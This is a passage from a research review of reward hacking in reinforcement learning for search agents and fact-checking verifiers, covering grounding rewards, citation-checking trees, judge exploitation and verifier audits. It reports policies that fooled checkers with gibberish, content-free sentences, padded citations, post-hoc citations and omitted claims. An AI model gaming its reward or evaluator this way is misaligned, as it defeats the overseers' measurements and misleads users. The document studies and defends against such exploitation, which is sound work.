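| Average | 43.1% | 44.7% | 60.8% | 69.7% |

The gain in accuracy is small but probably real. Exact match rose on all seven test sets, and three further training runs averaged between 44.2% and 44.6%. Accuracy rose most on 2Wiki, where the faithfulness score hardly changed, and least on Natural Questions, where the faithfulness score rose most. These results don't support Xu, Wu and colleagues' conclusion that more faithful reasoning leads to more accurate answers.

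The checker that supplied the reward also produced the values in the two right-hand columns. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged only agents trained without that reward, so no independent judge has confirmed the gain in faithfulness. The checker's instructions are also loose, since they require only that the reasoning "considers" the retrieved information. A policy could perhaps satisfy them by opening each piece of reasoning with a remark about the search results.

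A variant of Search-R1 suggests that the score can miss real use of evidence. Its training included a reward for correct formatting, and it often went straight from the passages to the next query without writing anything about them. The checker scored it as taking account of the passages only 36.3% of the time, yet its exact match was 43.6%, slightly above ordinary Search-R1. Reinforcement learning on the same base model without a search engine reached only 27.6%, so the variant must have made considerable use of its passages without writing about them. The score measures what the agent writes about its evidence, and an agent can improve that writing without relying more on the evidence.

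Xu, Wu and colleagues report one case that they call reward hacking. When they applied the faithfulness reward from the start, the faithfulness score reached 76.6% but exact match was only 43.3%. When they rewarded only correctness for the first pass through the data and then phased in the faithfulness reward, faithfulness was 69.7% and exact match 44.7%, as shown in the table. The evidence for hacking is thin, because more than half of the difference in average exact match comes from Bamboogle, where the two agents differ by seven answers out of 125. The first agent may also have really been better grounded and a little less accurate, and checking that would require a second judge of faithfulness.

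### Rewarding entailment by supplied evidence

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that answered in one turn from evidence supplied in advance, rather than a search agent. In one task, the model listed five likely heart diagnoses for an intensive-care patient, with reasons. In the other, it answered multiple-choice questions from the US bar exam.

For the medical task, a small biomedical classifier compares the model's reasoning with one part of the evidence at a time, such as the physical exam or an imaging report. For each part $p$ it computes

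$$\Delta(p)=P(\text{entailed}\mid p)-P(\text{contradicted}\mid p),$$

and the grounding score is whichever $\Delta(p)$ lies furthest from zero. This score counts twice as much as correctness in the reward. Checking one part at a time keeps a relevant finding from getting lost in a long record, but it also lets a single part decide the score. If the physical exam gives +0.9 and two imaging reports give −0.8 each, the reasoning scores +0.9, although the average is −0.23.

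The classifier's verdicts can be hard to understand. For one patient, a model trained on example answers correctly diagnosed a type of heart attack. It cited a blood test, a stress test and clots in the heart, all of which are in the record, but its reasoning scored −0.35. The EvidenceRL model cited the same two tests and a blocked artery, and scored +0.93.

To separate the effects of the rewards, Tamo and colleagues also trained three models without the grounding score. In this table, F1 measures how well the top three diagnoses match the patient's actual ones, and grounding is the average of $\Delta$ over the evidence, multiplied by 100.

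| Model | Measure | Untrained | Correctness and format | With grounding reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | F1 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 54.5 |
| | Grounding | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | F1 | 44.2 | 49.7 | 46.8 |
| | Grounding | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | F1 | 46.5 | 54.2 | 49.3 |
| | Grounding | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

In the paper's main result, Llama-3.2-3B improved on both measures, with F1 rising from 37.0 to 54.5, but rewarding correctness produced the whole gain in F1. Adding the grounding reward lowered F1 by 3 to 5 points in every model and raised grounding by 12 to 21 points. That may be a good trade in medicine, where a doctor has to check the reasons, but these results aren't evidence that better grounding makes answers more accurate.

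The grounding scores in the table come from the classifier that supplied the reward, so Tamo and colleagues regraded five medical models with DeBERTa, a general-purpose classifier. The share of correct diagnoses with supporting evidence rose by 1.0 to 15.5 points under DeBERTa, compared with 5.9 to 19.5 under the original classifier. They suggest the gains look smaller because DeBERTa has no biomedical training. The gains would also look smaller if the policy had partly learned the original classifier's errors, and the two explanations are hard to separate.

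This regrading is the best evidence in the paper that grounding really improved, but it compares fully trained models with untrained ones. Rewarding correctness alone raised Llama-3.2-3B's grounding from 45.3 to 56.4, so part of the confirmed gain would probably have appeared without the grounding reward. DeBERTa would also have to grade the models rewarded only for correctness (the middle column) to isolate the grounding reward's effect.

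No second evaluator checked the legal results. The share of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers that were supported by evidence rose from 32.8% to 67.6% on the measure used in training. The model's accuracy rose from 57.3% to 60.7%, which is well within the margin of error of about 9 points.

### Checking where the sources come from

Neither of these rewards depends on whether two passages are independent. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, built one that does. The researchers, from Peking University, Tencent and Renmin University, grade each answer with a decision tree of six layers:

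1. A main claim cites a document that exists and is on topic.
2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Their support traces back to at least two separate origins. Two copies of a press release count as one.
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. If they agree, the answer neither overstates nor understates them. If they conflict, it says which source takes which side.
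6. If they conflict, the answer weighs them sensibly by authority, date and consistency.

The label is the number of the first layer the answer fails, or 7 if it fails none. When the documents agree, grading stops after layer 5. If four sites copied Curie's wrong birth year of 1876 from one page, an answer citing all four would get label 3. The tree grades an answer only against the retrieved documents, so an answer could still get label 7 if it relied on two independent pages that were both wrong.

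Zhao and colleagues applied the tree to 256 logged answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant. All had passed a check for correctness, so a correctness reward would have given them the maximum score. But in 85 of them (33.2%), the cited sources traced back to a single origin. Another 32 ignored a conflict between documents, and 23 had no valid citation.

Real answers rarely reach the deeper layers, so training examples of every kind of failure were made by rewriting answers and, where necessary, planting documents. A 4-billion-parameter checker trained on these examples gave exactly the right label on 83.9% of a 1,160-item benchmark built the same way. The checker then supplied the reward for an 8-billion-parameter policy, Qwen3-8B, with label $y$ earning $(y-1)/6$. The policy received a question with a fixed set of documents and wrote only the final answer. After 200 training steps,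 the mean label on 512 questions rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Gemini 3.1 Pro assigned those labels and had not supplied the reward, which makes the result more convincing than the faithfulness scores for VERITAS. But Gemini was only partly independent. It followed the same tree as the checker, so it could catch the checker's mistakes but not a fault in the tree. It had also screened the benchmark and, apparently, the checker's training examples.

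### How much of the gain was learning to cite?

The number of answers with label 1 fell from 186 to 20, while the mean label among the other answers rose only from 3.88 to 4.32. If the answers that left label 1 had averaged 3.88, like those already above it, the overall mean would have risen to 3.77. That rise would have been just over two-thirds of the total gain.

An answer can draw on its documents without citing them. Zhao and colleagues found that the smaller Qwen3-4B cited something in only 12 of 256 answers, although the answers visibly drew on the documents. In a run with written reasoning, it followed through on eight of its 74 stated intentions to cite. For such a model, learning to cite is mostly learning a format, which is useful to readers but doesn't change what the answer is based on.

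The label counts also show how often answers failed at each layer, out of those that reached it:

| Layer | Failed before training | Failed after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid citation | 186 of 512 (36%) | 20 of 512 (4%) |
| 2. Two supporting documents | 42 of 326 (13%) | 4 of 492 (1%) |
| 3. Separate origins | 123 of 284 (43%) | 172 of 488 (35%) |
| 4. Conflict acknowledged | 63 of 161 (39%) | 110 of 316 (35%) |
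| 5. Sources fairly represented | 53 of 98 (54%) | 123 of 206 (60%) |

After training, the policy almost never failed the two layers that an answer can often pass by adding citations. It improved much less at recognizing copies and conflicts, and not at all at representing its sources fairly. The results for these later layers may understate its progress, because many more answers reached them after training and some of those answers may have come from harder questions. The number of answers that passed every layer doubled, from 25 to 50. Zhao and colleagues are right that the gain goes beyond citation format, but format accounts for most of it.

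They did not measure whether the answers became more or less accurate, and they claim no gain in task performance.

### The honest ceiling

If everything that supports a claim has one origin, a truthful answer can't earn a label above layer 3. The "honest ceiling", a term from Zhao and colleagues, is the highest label that a truthful answer can earn from a given set of documents. An answer scores above it only if the grader has mistaken copies for independent sources. If such answers become more common during training, the policy has probably learned to cause this mistake.

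Training would reinforce answers that fool the checker. On single-origin documents, a truthful answer earns at most 0.33, while one that wrongly passes layer 3 earns at least 0.50 and possibly 1. Layer 1's instructions require a factual claim, so an answer that only admits the documents don't settle the question should get label 1 and earn nothing.

Comparing labels with the ceiling would be an unusually clean test for reward hacking, especially with fixed documents, because the policy then can't raise the ceiling by finding better ones. Zhao and colleagues describe this test but report no results. Answers with labels above 3 rose from 161 to 316, but these counts can't replace the test because nobody has reported how many of the 512 questions had single-origin documents.

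### Shortcuts through the evidence

A policy can also earn the support reward by choosing which evidence to retrieve and how to cite it. Studies with fixed documents, including EvidenceRL and the work on the six-layer tree, rule out some of these shortcuts by design.

| Shortcut | Where it has appeared | Possible with fixed documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering from memory without searching | In training against a fact-checker | No, but the policy can ignore the documents |
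| Choosing agreeable passages | In tests of agents, not in training | Only in the choice of what to cite |
| Treating copies as corroboration | In agents trained for correct answers | Yes |
| Attaching citations afterward | In agents with and without such training | Yes |

**Answering from memory.** The medical agent stopped searching while it trained against GPT-4o-mini. Searching has also declined, though less severely, under other rewards. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agents trained with two earlier methods, AutoRefine and ReSeek, issued fewer distinct queries as training went on. AutoRefine includes a reward for using retrieved evidence, so rewarding the use of evidence doesn't guarantee that an agent keeps exploring. An agent can also keep searching but rely on its memory. *Contextual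 Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes agents that search mainly to confirm a guess. No study has measured whether training against a fact-checker makes this more common.

A support reward could plausibly encourage an agent to search for passages that agree with what it already believes. An agent that believes Marie Curie was born in 1876 can search for "Marie Curie born 1876" and find a page with that mistake, and the fact-checker will correctly judge that the page supports the claim. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on collections with equal numbers of sources for a right and a wrong answer. Suggesting the wrong answer before the search lowered accuracy by up to 43.5 points, mostly because agents adopted that answer instead of hedging. Biased searching is only one explanation, since agents may have trusted the user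 when the suggestion came from one. The study also involved no training, so it did not test whether a support reward encourages biased searching.

**Treating copies as corroboration.** The Yuanbao answers came from logged training rollouts, but there is no comparison from before training, so we can't tell whether training caused the problem. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) made such a comparison in *EchoSpec*. They added paraphrased copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection that still contained the correct source. With eight copies, Qwen2.5-7B switched to the false answer on 61% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. Search-R1, which started from that model and was trained on exact match, switched on 66%. Two more runs with the same recipe gave 63% and 69%, so training seems to make the problem slightly worse.

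The copies mislead the agent mainly by keeping it from retrieving the correct source. They fill the top search results, and the agent stops early. In rollouts that retrieved the correct source, the base model gave the false answer 39% of the time with one copy and 31% with eight, so extra copies did no further harm in those rollouts. But the share of rollouts that retrieved the source fell from 53% to 20%. A claim-level fact-checker would probably not help, since every copy entails the false claim. The agent could earn the full reward for support from its first search, and if the reward also penalized contradictions, finding the correct source could only lower it.

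Yang and colleagues reduced the switching rate to about 30% by training the agent on demonstrations of persistent searching, then giving full reward for a correct answer only if the agent had retrieved the original source. This is the clearest case of a reward changing how an agent gathers evidence, though the method requires knowing the right source for every training question. They also deleted the evidence for some questions to see whether agents would admit that they couldn't answer. Qwen2.5-7B admitted this 47% of the time before exact-match training and 3–14% of the time afterward.

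A model can write an answer first and then look for a passage to cite. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) tests for this by copying four words from a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited, then asking the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the original article was still available.

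On three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved its citation in 9–15% of cases. Search-R1 and two other agents, all trained from that model to give correct answers, did no better overall. The samples were large enough to detect a change of about 7 points. The test shows that these citations depend partly on matching words, but the model may still have used the passage it cited first. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, and none of the agents had trained with a reward for support. Such a reward would probably discourage citing the cartoon, which doesn't support the answer, but it would not discourage attaching the Ledger article afterward, because that citation is correct.

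## Is a more accurate fact-checker harder to exploit?

A more accurate fact-checker can block only the shortcuts that depend on wrong verdicts, so it would not stop an agent from attaching correct citations after the fact. Studies disagree about how well greater accuracy blocks the other shortcuts. In rubric grading, a better judge greatly reduced exploitation, but in mathematics, a checker with better test scores trained a worse model. Neither setting involves search, but both results show which of a checker's mistakes matter in training.

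### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, and a judge marked each criterion as met or not. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and another used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model. The reference was a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) that were not used to compute the reward.

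| Judge | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

To measure exploitation, the researchers had the policy answer the same 300 test questions every 25 training steps. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the previous checkpoint and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39, the share is 39%. A criterion isn't counted if even one panel member approves it, so the measure probably understates the problem.

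The rise from 39% to 65% mentioned earlier came from medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend.

GPT-4o-mini's reward kept rising after the panel's score for the same answers had leveled off, so wrong credits must have been accumulating. A rising share of wrong credits among the new ones doesn't by itself prove growing exploitation, because the policy writes new answers at each checkpoint and some criteria gain or lose credit by chance. Once real improvement slows, these chance changes make up more of the new credits, even if the number of wrong ones stays the same. The two policies also diverged on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. The one trained against GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 at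 step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained against GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end, at 0.316.

The stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made the same kinds of mistakes as GPT-4o-mini, but less often. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit into three groups of similar size: criteria the answer only partly met, content the judge inferred but the answer never stated, and loose matches on topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the split among the three groups was nearly the same.

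A better judge also could not fix the rubric, in which about 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something. Judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers. They rated the answers of the policy trained against GPT-OSS-120B as more complete but less correct, less relevant and much less concise. Still, overall quality fell by only 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 points for the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini.

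This comparison rests on one run per judge and field, and the judges differ in more than accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B reasons at length before giving a verdict, which may itself affect how easily it is exploited. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Policies trained against reasoning judges learned to write answers that fooled the independent evaluator too.

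Other evidence also favors more accurate judges when the differences in accuracy are large. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that, within a model family, policies exploit weaker judges faster, though its result on accuracy covers only judges without special training. Gupta and Joshi report that judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges with 92% or more improved it.

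### Better test scores, worse training

The main evidence against relying on accuracy comes from Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with known answers. Rules first compared its answers with the reference answers. These rules almost never accept a wrong answer, but they reject some right ones, such as 45° when the reference is π/4, so a language model rechecked the answers they rejected.

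The table shows how several models did on these rechecks. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the model accepts. The fourth column shows how often the model accepted an empty symbol, such as a single brace, as a correct answer. The last column is the average score of the policy's best checkpoint on six benchmarks.

| Second-stage checker | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Policy's score |
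|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | – | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 55.6 |
| general-verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 57.0 |
| xVerify-3B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | – |

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on about 20,000 examples of checking, which improved its precision and recall. But around step 450 of training a policy against this checker, the policy's reward jumped, and GPT-4o's assessment of its answers later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character or a long stretch of gibberish. The checker also failed on two other training sets. On one, a set of general science questions, the policy scored 35.9%, slightly below its 36.4% before training.

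These results don't show that accuracy is harmful. The two most accurate checkers in the table did well, and the fine-tuned checker was about as accurate as the original on problems from the set used in the main training runs. Its precision on rechecks there was 0.69, against 0.70 before fine-tuning. With the rules included, fine-tuning raised recall from 96.8% to 97.3% and lowered precision from 98.6% to 98.3%. The two checkers still led to very different training runs.

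It is less clear why only one of them failed. The released DeepSeek model also accepted an empty symbol almost a quarter of the time. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to exploit it, but the same starting policy did exploit the fine-tuned version. The released model may have escaped exploitation by chance, since they trained against it on only one of the three sets. Chance matters a good deal in such training. Gupta and Joshi report that five of ten training runs against one judge on mathematics collapsed. Exploits can also be very rare at the start of training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), only 19 of a starting policy's 174,760 responses fit any of 14 known exploit patterns.

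Whether a checker writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict may matter more than a few points of accuracy. xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the DeepSeek models reason first, and Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading answer can disrupt that reasoning. In training with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. But general-verifier also writes out its reasoning, and training with it produced good policies even though it accepted 28.5% of wrong answers that came with a fake explanation.

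### Three levels of attack

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, tested models that score each step of a mathematical solution. Their attacks get stronger at each level:

- **Editing.** They reworded solutions, which should leave the score alone, or inserted errors, which should lower it.
- **Searching.** They used the scorer's own gradients to find strings of tokens that raise its scores for wrong solutions.
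- **Training.** They trained a small policy with the scorer as its only reward, and compared the reward with the share of problems it solved.

| Test | Skywork scorer | Qwen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Average drop after inserting a false assumption | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Score of wrong solutions, before and after adding 100 tokens | 0.305 → 0.924 | 0.287 → 0.245 |
| Reward after training | above 0.8 | 1.0 |
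| Problems solved after training | 3–4% at best | 0% |

The first row uses the 7-billion-parameter version of Skywork, and the others use the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which was much easier to fool. The problems in the middle row were not used in the search for tokens.

The Qwen scorer did better on these first two tests and then failed completely in training. The policy learned to answer every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". This scorer looks for mistakes and gives a solution the score of its worst step. A sentence without any mathematics contains no mistake, so the high score is arguably correct. The error is then in the specification, much as it was when the medical agent got credit for one-sentence answers.

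The policy trained against Skywork wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. When the researchers reworded these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy had scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain came from wording. The other 57% did not necessarily come from better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost nothing.

The low accuracy is weak evidence of reward hacking because the policy could solve hardly any of the problems before training. It had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems came from AIME, a hard competition for school students. Even a perfect scorer might not have improved it much. The stronger evidence is that the policy earned the maximum reward while solving none of the problems.

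### Why average accuracy is the wrong quantity

Accuracy counts wrong acceptances and wrong rejections equally, and it depends on the share of items that should be accepted. In the rubric study, the untrained policy met roughly 30% of the medical criteria. If the panel accepts 30%, a judge that rejected everything would agree with it 70% of the time. That is higher than the 61.9% agreement of another candidate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a policy could learn nothing from a judge that always rejects. On the same assumption, about 31% of the credits given by GPT-4o-mini, which has 83% agreement, are wrong, compared with 15% for GPT-OSS-120B.

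Even a precise count of wrong credits wouldn't show whether the policy can produce them at will. The policy can't control random errors, which scale the learning signal by the factor $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$ from the earlier formula for the support rate. $J$ is the checker's acceptance rate for right answers minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show in *Rate or Fate?* that under GRPO, a right answer's expected advantage exceeds a wrong one's by $J/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the spread of rewards within the group. Noise only slows training if $J$ is positive, but training favors wrong answers if $J$ is negative. Rad and colleagues saw this reversal when they randomly flipped rewards on programming tasks.

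Policies can tolerate a lot of such noise. In a run described by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% even with the rewards flipped for 40% of mathematics questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4. Even when noise only slows learning, limited training time or a KL penalty can leave the policy permanently worse.

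This analysis assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer, which isn't true in the earlier example of two writing styles. $J$ was 0.85 for the original style and 0.30 for the vaguer one. Both values are positive, so within either style a supported claim still earns more than an unsupported one. Yet switching to the vaguer style raised the reward while real support fell, and changing style may be easier for a policy than getting more claims right.

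To find out when such a change does damage, Egashira and colleagues repeated their experiment with planted trigger words, using many three-token phrases as the triggers. For each phrase, they averaged the advantages that a perfect checker would have given the answers that contained it before training. If the phrase was common and this average was negative, rewarding the phrase made the policy collapse, because the phrase appeared alongside bad arithmetic. If the average was positive, the policy kept some of its skill but stopped improving.

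An exploit's initial frequency also matters in theory. In a small neural model, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) finds that when exploits are common at the start, the checker accepts more answers over time while fewer are correct. When exploits are rare enough at the start, acceptance and correctness rise together throughout the recorded period. In both experiments, the outcome depends on the policy as well as the checker, so testing the checker alone could not have predicted it.

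### Wrong acceptances, wrong rejections and shared errors

Language-model checkers tend to accept too much. On one mathematics benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a language model wrongly accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% and wrongly accepted none. At the same value of $J$, wrong acceptances do more harm than wrong rejections. On programming tasks with $J$ at 0.3, a policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrong acceptances and 16.0 when most were wrong rejections, compared with 20.8 without noise.

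When a checker wrongly rejects good behavior, the policy gets no reward for it, but can often find a way around the rejection. When Egashira and colleagues made their checker reject every answer in English, a Qwen model learned to do its arithmetic in Chinese and kept improving. The medical agent was also a Qwen model that switched to Chinese, which makes it more plausible that GPT-4o-mini judged English claims more harshly than Chinese ones, though nobody has tested this.

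If a fact-checker often rejects fair paraphrases, the policy can avoid the penalty by copying sentences from the passages. This may make the answer worse for the reader, whereas doing arithmetic in Chinese does not make the arithmetic worse.

A checker often makes the same mistake on every rollout in a GRPO group. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, measured this in 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems, and found a correlation of 0.53 between errors in the same group. The equivalent number of independent errors is

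$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53}\approx 1.7.$$

Some of the correlation may arise only because certain questions are harder to check than others, as Xin acknowledges.

Shared errors can do less harm than independent ones. If the checker wrongly accepts all eight answers in a group, they earn equal rewards and the group produces no update. Errors that affect only some of the answers can push the policy in the wrong direction. In programming experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered performance by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason is that many groups are entirely right or entirely wrong. Flipping every reward in such a group leaves the rewards equal, but flipping only one creates a false difference.

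For a search agent, the effect would depend on what the rollouts retrieve. If all eight find the same passage and the checker misreads it the same way each time, the mistake largely cancels out. If only two find it, training rewards the queries that retrieved it.

### Is a moderate signal safer?

Ji and colleagues recommended a moderate signal over a strong one. They measured the signal by the support rate, which combines several properties. The table compares four hypothetical checkers on a policy whose claims are actually supported 60% of the time.

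| Checker | Accepts supported claims | Accepts unsupported claims | Accuracy | Support rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 67% | 0% | 80% | 40% | 0.67 |
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 80% | 56% | 0.60 |
| Lenient | 100% | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% | 0 |

The first three checkers are equally accurate, but their support rates run from 40% to 80%. By Ji and colleagues' labels, the balanced checker would give a moderate signal and the lenient one a strong signal, although the lenient one is worse at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. The table also can't show which unsupported claims the lenient checker accepts. Accepting a random half of them slows training, but if the checker accepts all the vague ones and rejects the rest, the policy can learn to make vague claims.

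GRPO needs rewards to differ between rollouts for the same question. For a single yes-or-no verdict with acceptance rate $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.50 at the classifier's 54% and 0.35 at GPT-4o-mini's 86%. By this measure, the supposedly strong checker gives the weaker signal. These figures are only illustrative, because the medical reward averaged several claims and penalized contradictions. But accuracy clearly did not determine whether the signal was useful in the medical setting. Meditron's signal collapsed, although after training for the task the same model was nearly as accurate as the classifier.

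Leniency explains the medical results better than strength does. The prompt's penalty on neutral verdicts probably made GPT-4o-mini more lenient, but the model also wrongly gave credit more often than it wrongly rejected claims in the rubric study, which used a different prompt. GPT-OSS-120B was more accurate and less lenient, and exploitation did not grow during training against it. A developer therefore has little reason to avoid an accurate checker out of concern that its signal might be too strong. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, however, a language-model judge's errors did no harm because they preserved the ranking of the rollouts.

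### From mathematics and rubrics to fact-checking

The mathematics results apply least directly, because a mathematics checker compares a short answer with a known reference, while a fact-checker compares claims with passages that the agent chose. The exploits would also differ. A system that extracts claims first would probably discard a single brace, since it contains no claim. Checkers that give a verdict directly may not keep the advantage they had in mathematics. MiniCheck is one of these, and Ramprasad and Wallace still raised its scores with phrases that had no content.

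Rubric grading is closer to fact-checking, because the judge marks one criterion at a time, much as a fact-checker marks one claim at a time. A fact-checker could make similar mistakes. It might pass "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1876" because the passage confirms the city, or pass the claim about Nobel Prizes because it seems to follow from a passage about a famous scientist. Splitting answers into single facts should prevent many mistakes of the first kind, which made up about a third of wrong credits in the rubric study, but it would not prevent the second kind.

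The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of agentic verification. The medical experiment did train a search agent against different checkers, but it had no independent verdicts on the agent's claims, so it can't show how each checker's error rates changed.

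Fact-checking is harder to protect than rubric grading because a fact-checker marks only the claims the policy makes, so the policy can raise its score by leaving out claims that might be marked false. With a rubric, the designer decides which points the judge will mark, so leaving them out can't raise the score.

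## How can exploitation be detected before and during training?

Before training starts, a developer can use the reward function to score answers written to exploit it and compare those scores with the scores of honest answers. This comparison reveals many weaknesses, including which omissions increase the reward. Other weaknesses appear only after the policy has changed how it writes, so the developer also needs measurements during training.

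### A task with a known true score

An audit is hard to evaluate when nobody knows exactly how good each answer is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* avoids this problem by using access-control policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's action. Each decision depends on ten features of the request, such as the user's role and whether a message contains personal data. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can find exactly the smallest sets of features that settle each decision.

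The model explains a decision in a few sentences, and a program lists the features the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to any of the smallest sets of features that settle the decision. Recall is the largest share of any one such set that the explanation cites. The true score is the F1 of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or for stating the wrong decision. For example, if the only smallest set has three features and the explanation cites those three and five others, precision is 3/8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.55.

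The researchers then built seven worse verifiers ("verifier" is the paper's word for whatever computes the reward). The "sufficiency" verifier rewards an explanation if the features it cites are enough to settle the decision, so an explanation that cites every feature always earns the reward. Another measures recall without precision, and a third checks only whether the explanation states the right decision. Of the remaining four, one adds random errors, one uses a policy with one rule missing, one merges similar features, and one has a language model list the cited features.

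To audit a verifier, the researchers had it score texts whose true scores they knew, including faithful explanations, half-complete ones and ones padded with every feature. They measured its selection error, which is the probability that it gives the higher score to the worse of two texts with different true scores, counting a tie as half an error. They also measured the signed gap, which is the verifier's average score minus the average true score. They call a verifier optimistic if this gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative.

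They then trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against each verifier. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where the last column has two figures, each comes from a separate run.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | Signed gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true score | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
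| The right decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| True score with 15% random errors | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| True score under an outdated policy | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| True score with similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| True score with features listed by a language model | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

Training on the true score reached an average of 0.871. By the end of the first sufficiency run, the verifier gave a score of 0.940, but the true score had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision failed because almost every explanation stated the right decision, so all the rewards in a group were equal and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

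The verifiers with low selection error did little or no harm, even when their scores were far from the truth. One of them was a language model, but it only listed the features an explanation cited, and a program did the rest. A fact-checker's verdicts are harder to get right than such a list, so this result is only weak evidence that a language model makes a safe fact-checker.

### What replicated

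A repeat of the experiment used new software, a second base model and several training settings. The sufficiency verifier overrated its policy's explanations by 0.14 to 0.31 in every setting. In all ten runs, training against the verifier gave a lower true score than training on the exact reward, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The models trained against the verifier always cited more features than their controls.

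The size of the loss did not replicate. It was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs. From the original runs, the researchers had fitted the formula

$$\text{loss}\approx\beta\,s\,u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error and $u$ is the share of training steps in which rewards differed within the group. The constant $\beta$ was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.207, almost exactly the observed 0.204. But in the first replication, the formula predicted a loss of 0.311 for the same verifier and the actual loss was 0.084. An audit like this can flag a dangerous verifier, but it can't predict how much a run will lose.

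The paper also recommends choosing a pessimistic verifier over an optimistic one when a perfect one isn't available. The original runs give this only limited support, because the verifier with 15% random errors had the same selection error as the recall-only verifier and reduced performance at least as much. The replication supports the advice better, since 15% random errors reduced performance by less than 0.02 and the recall-only verifier reduced it by 0.12.

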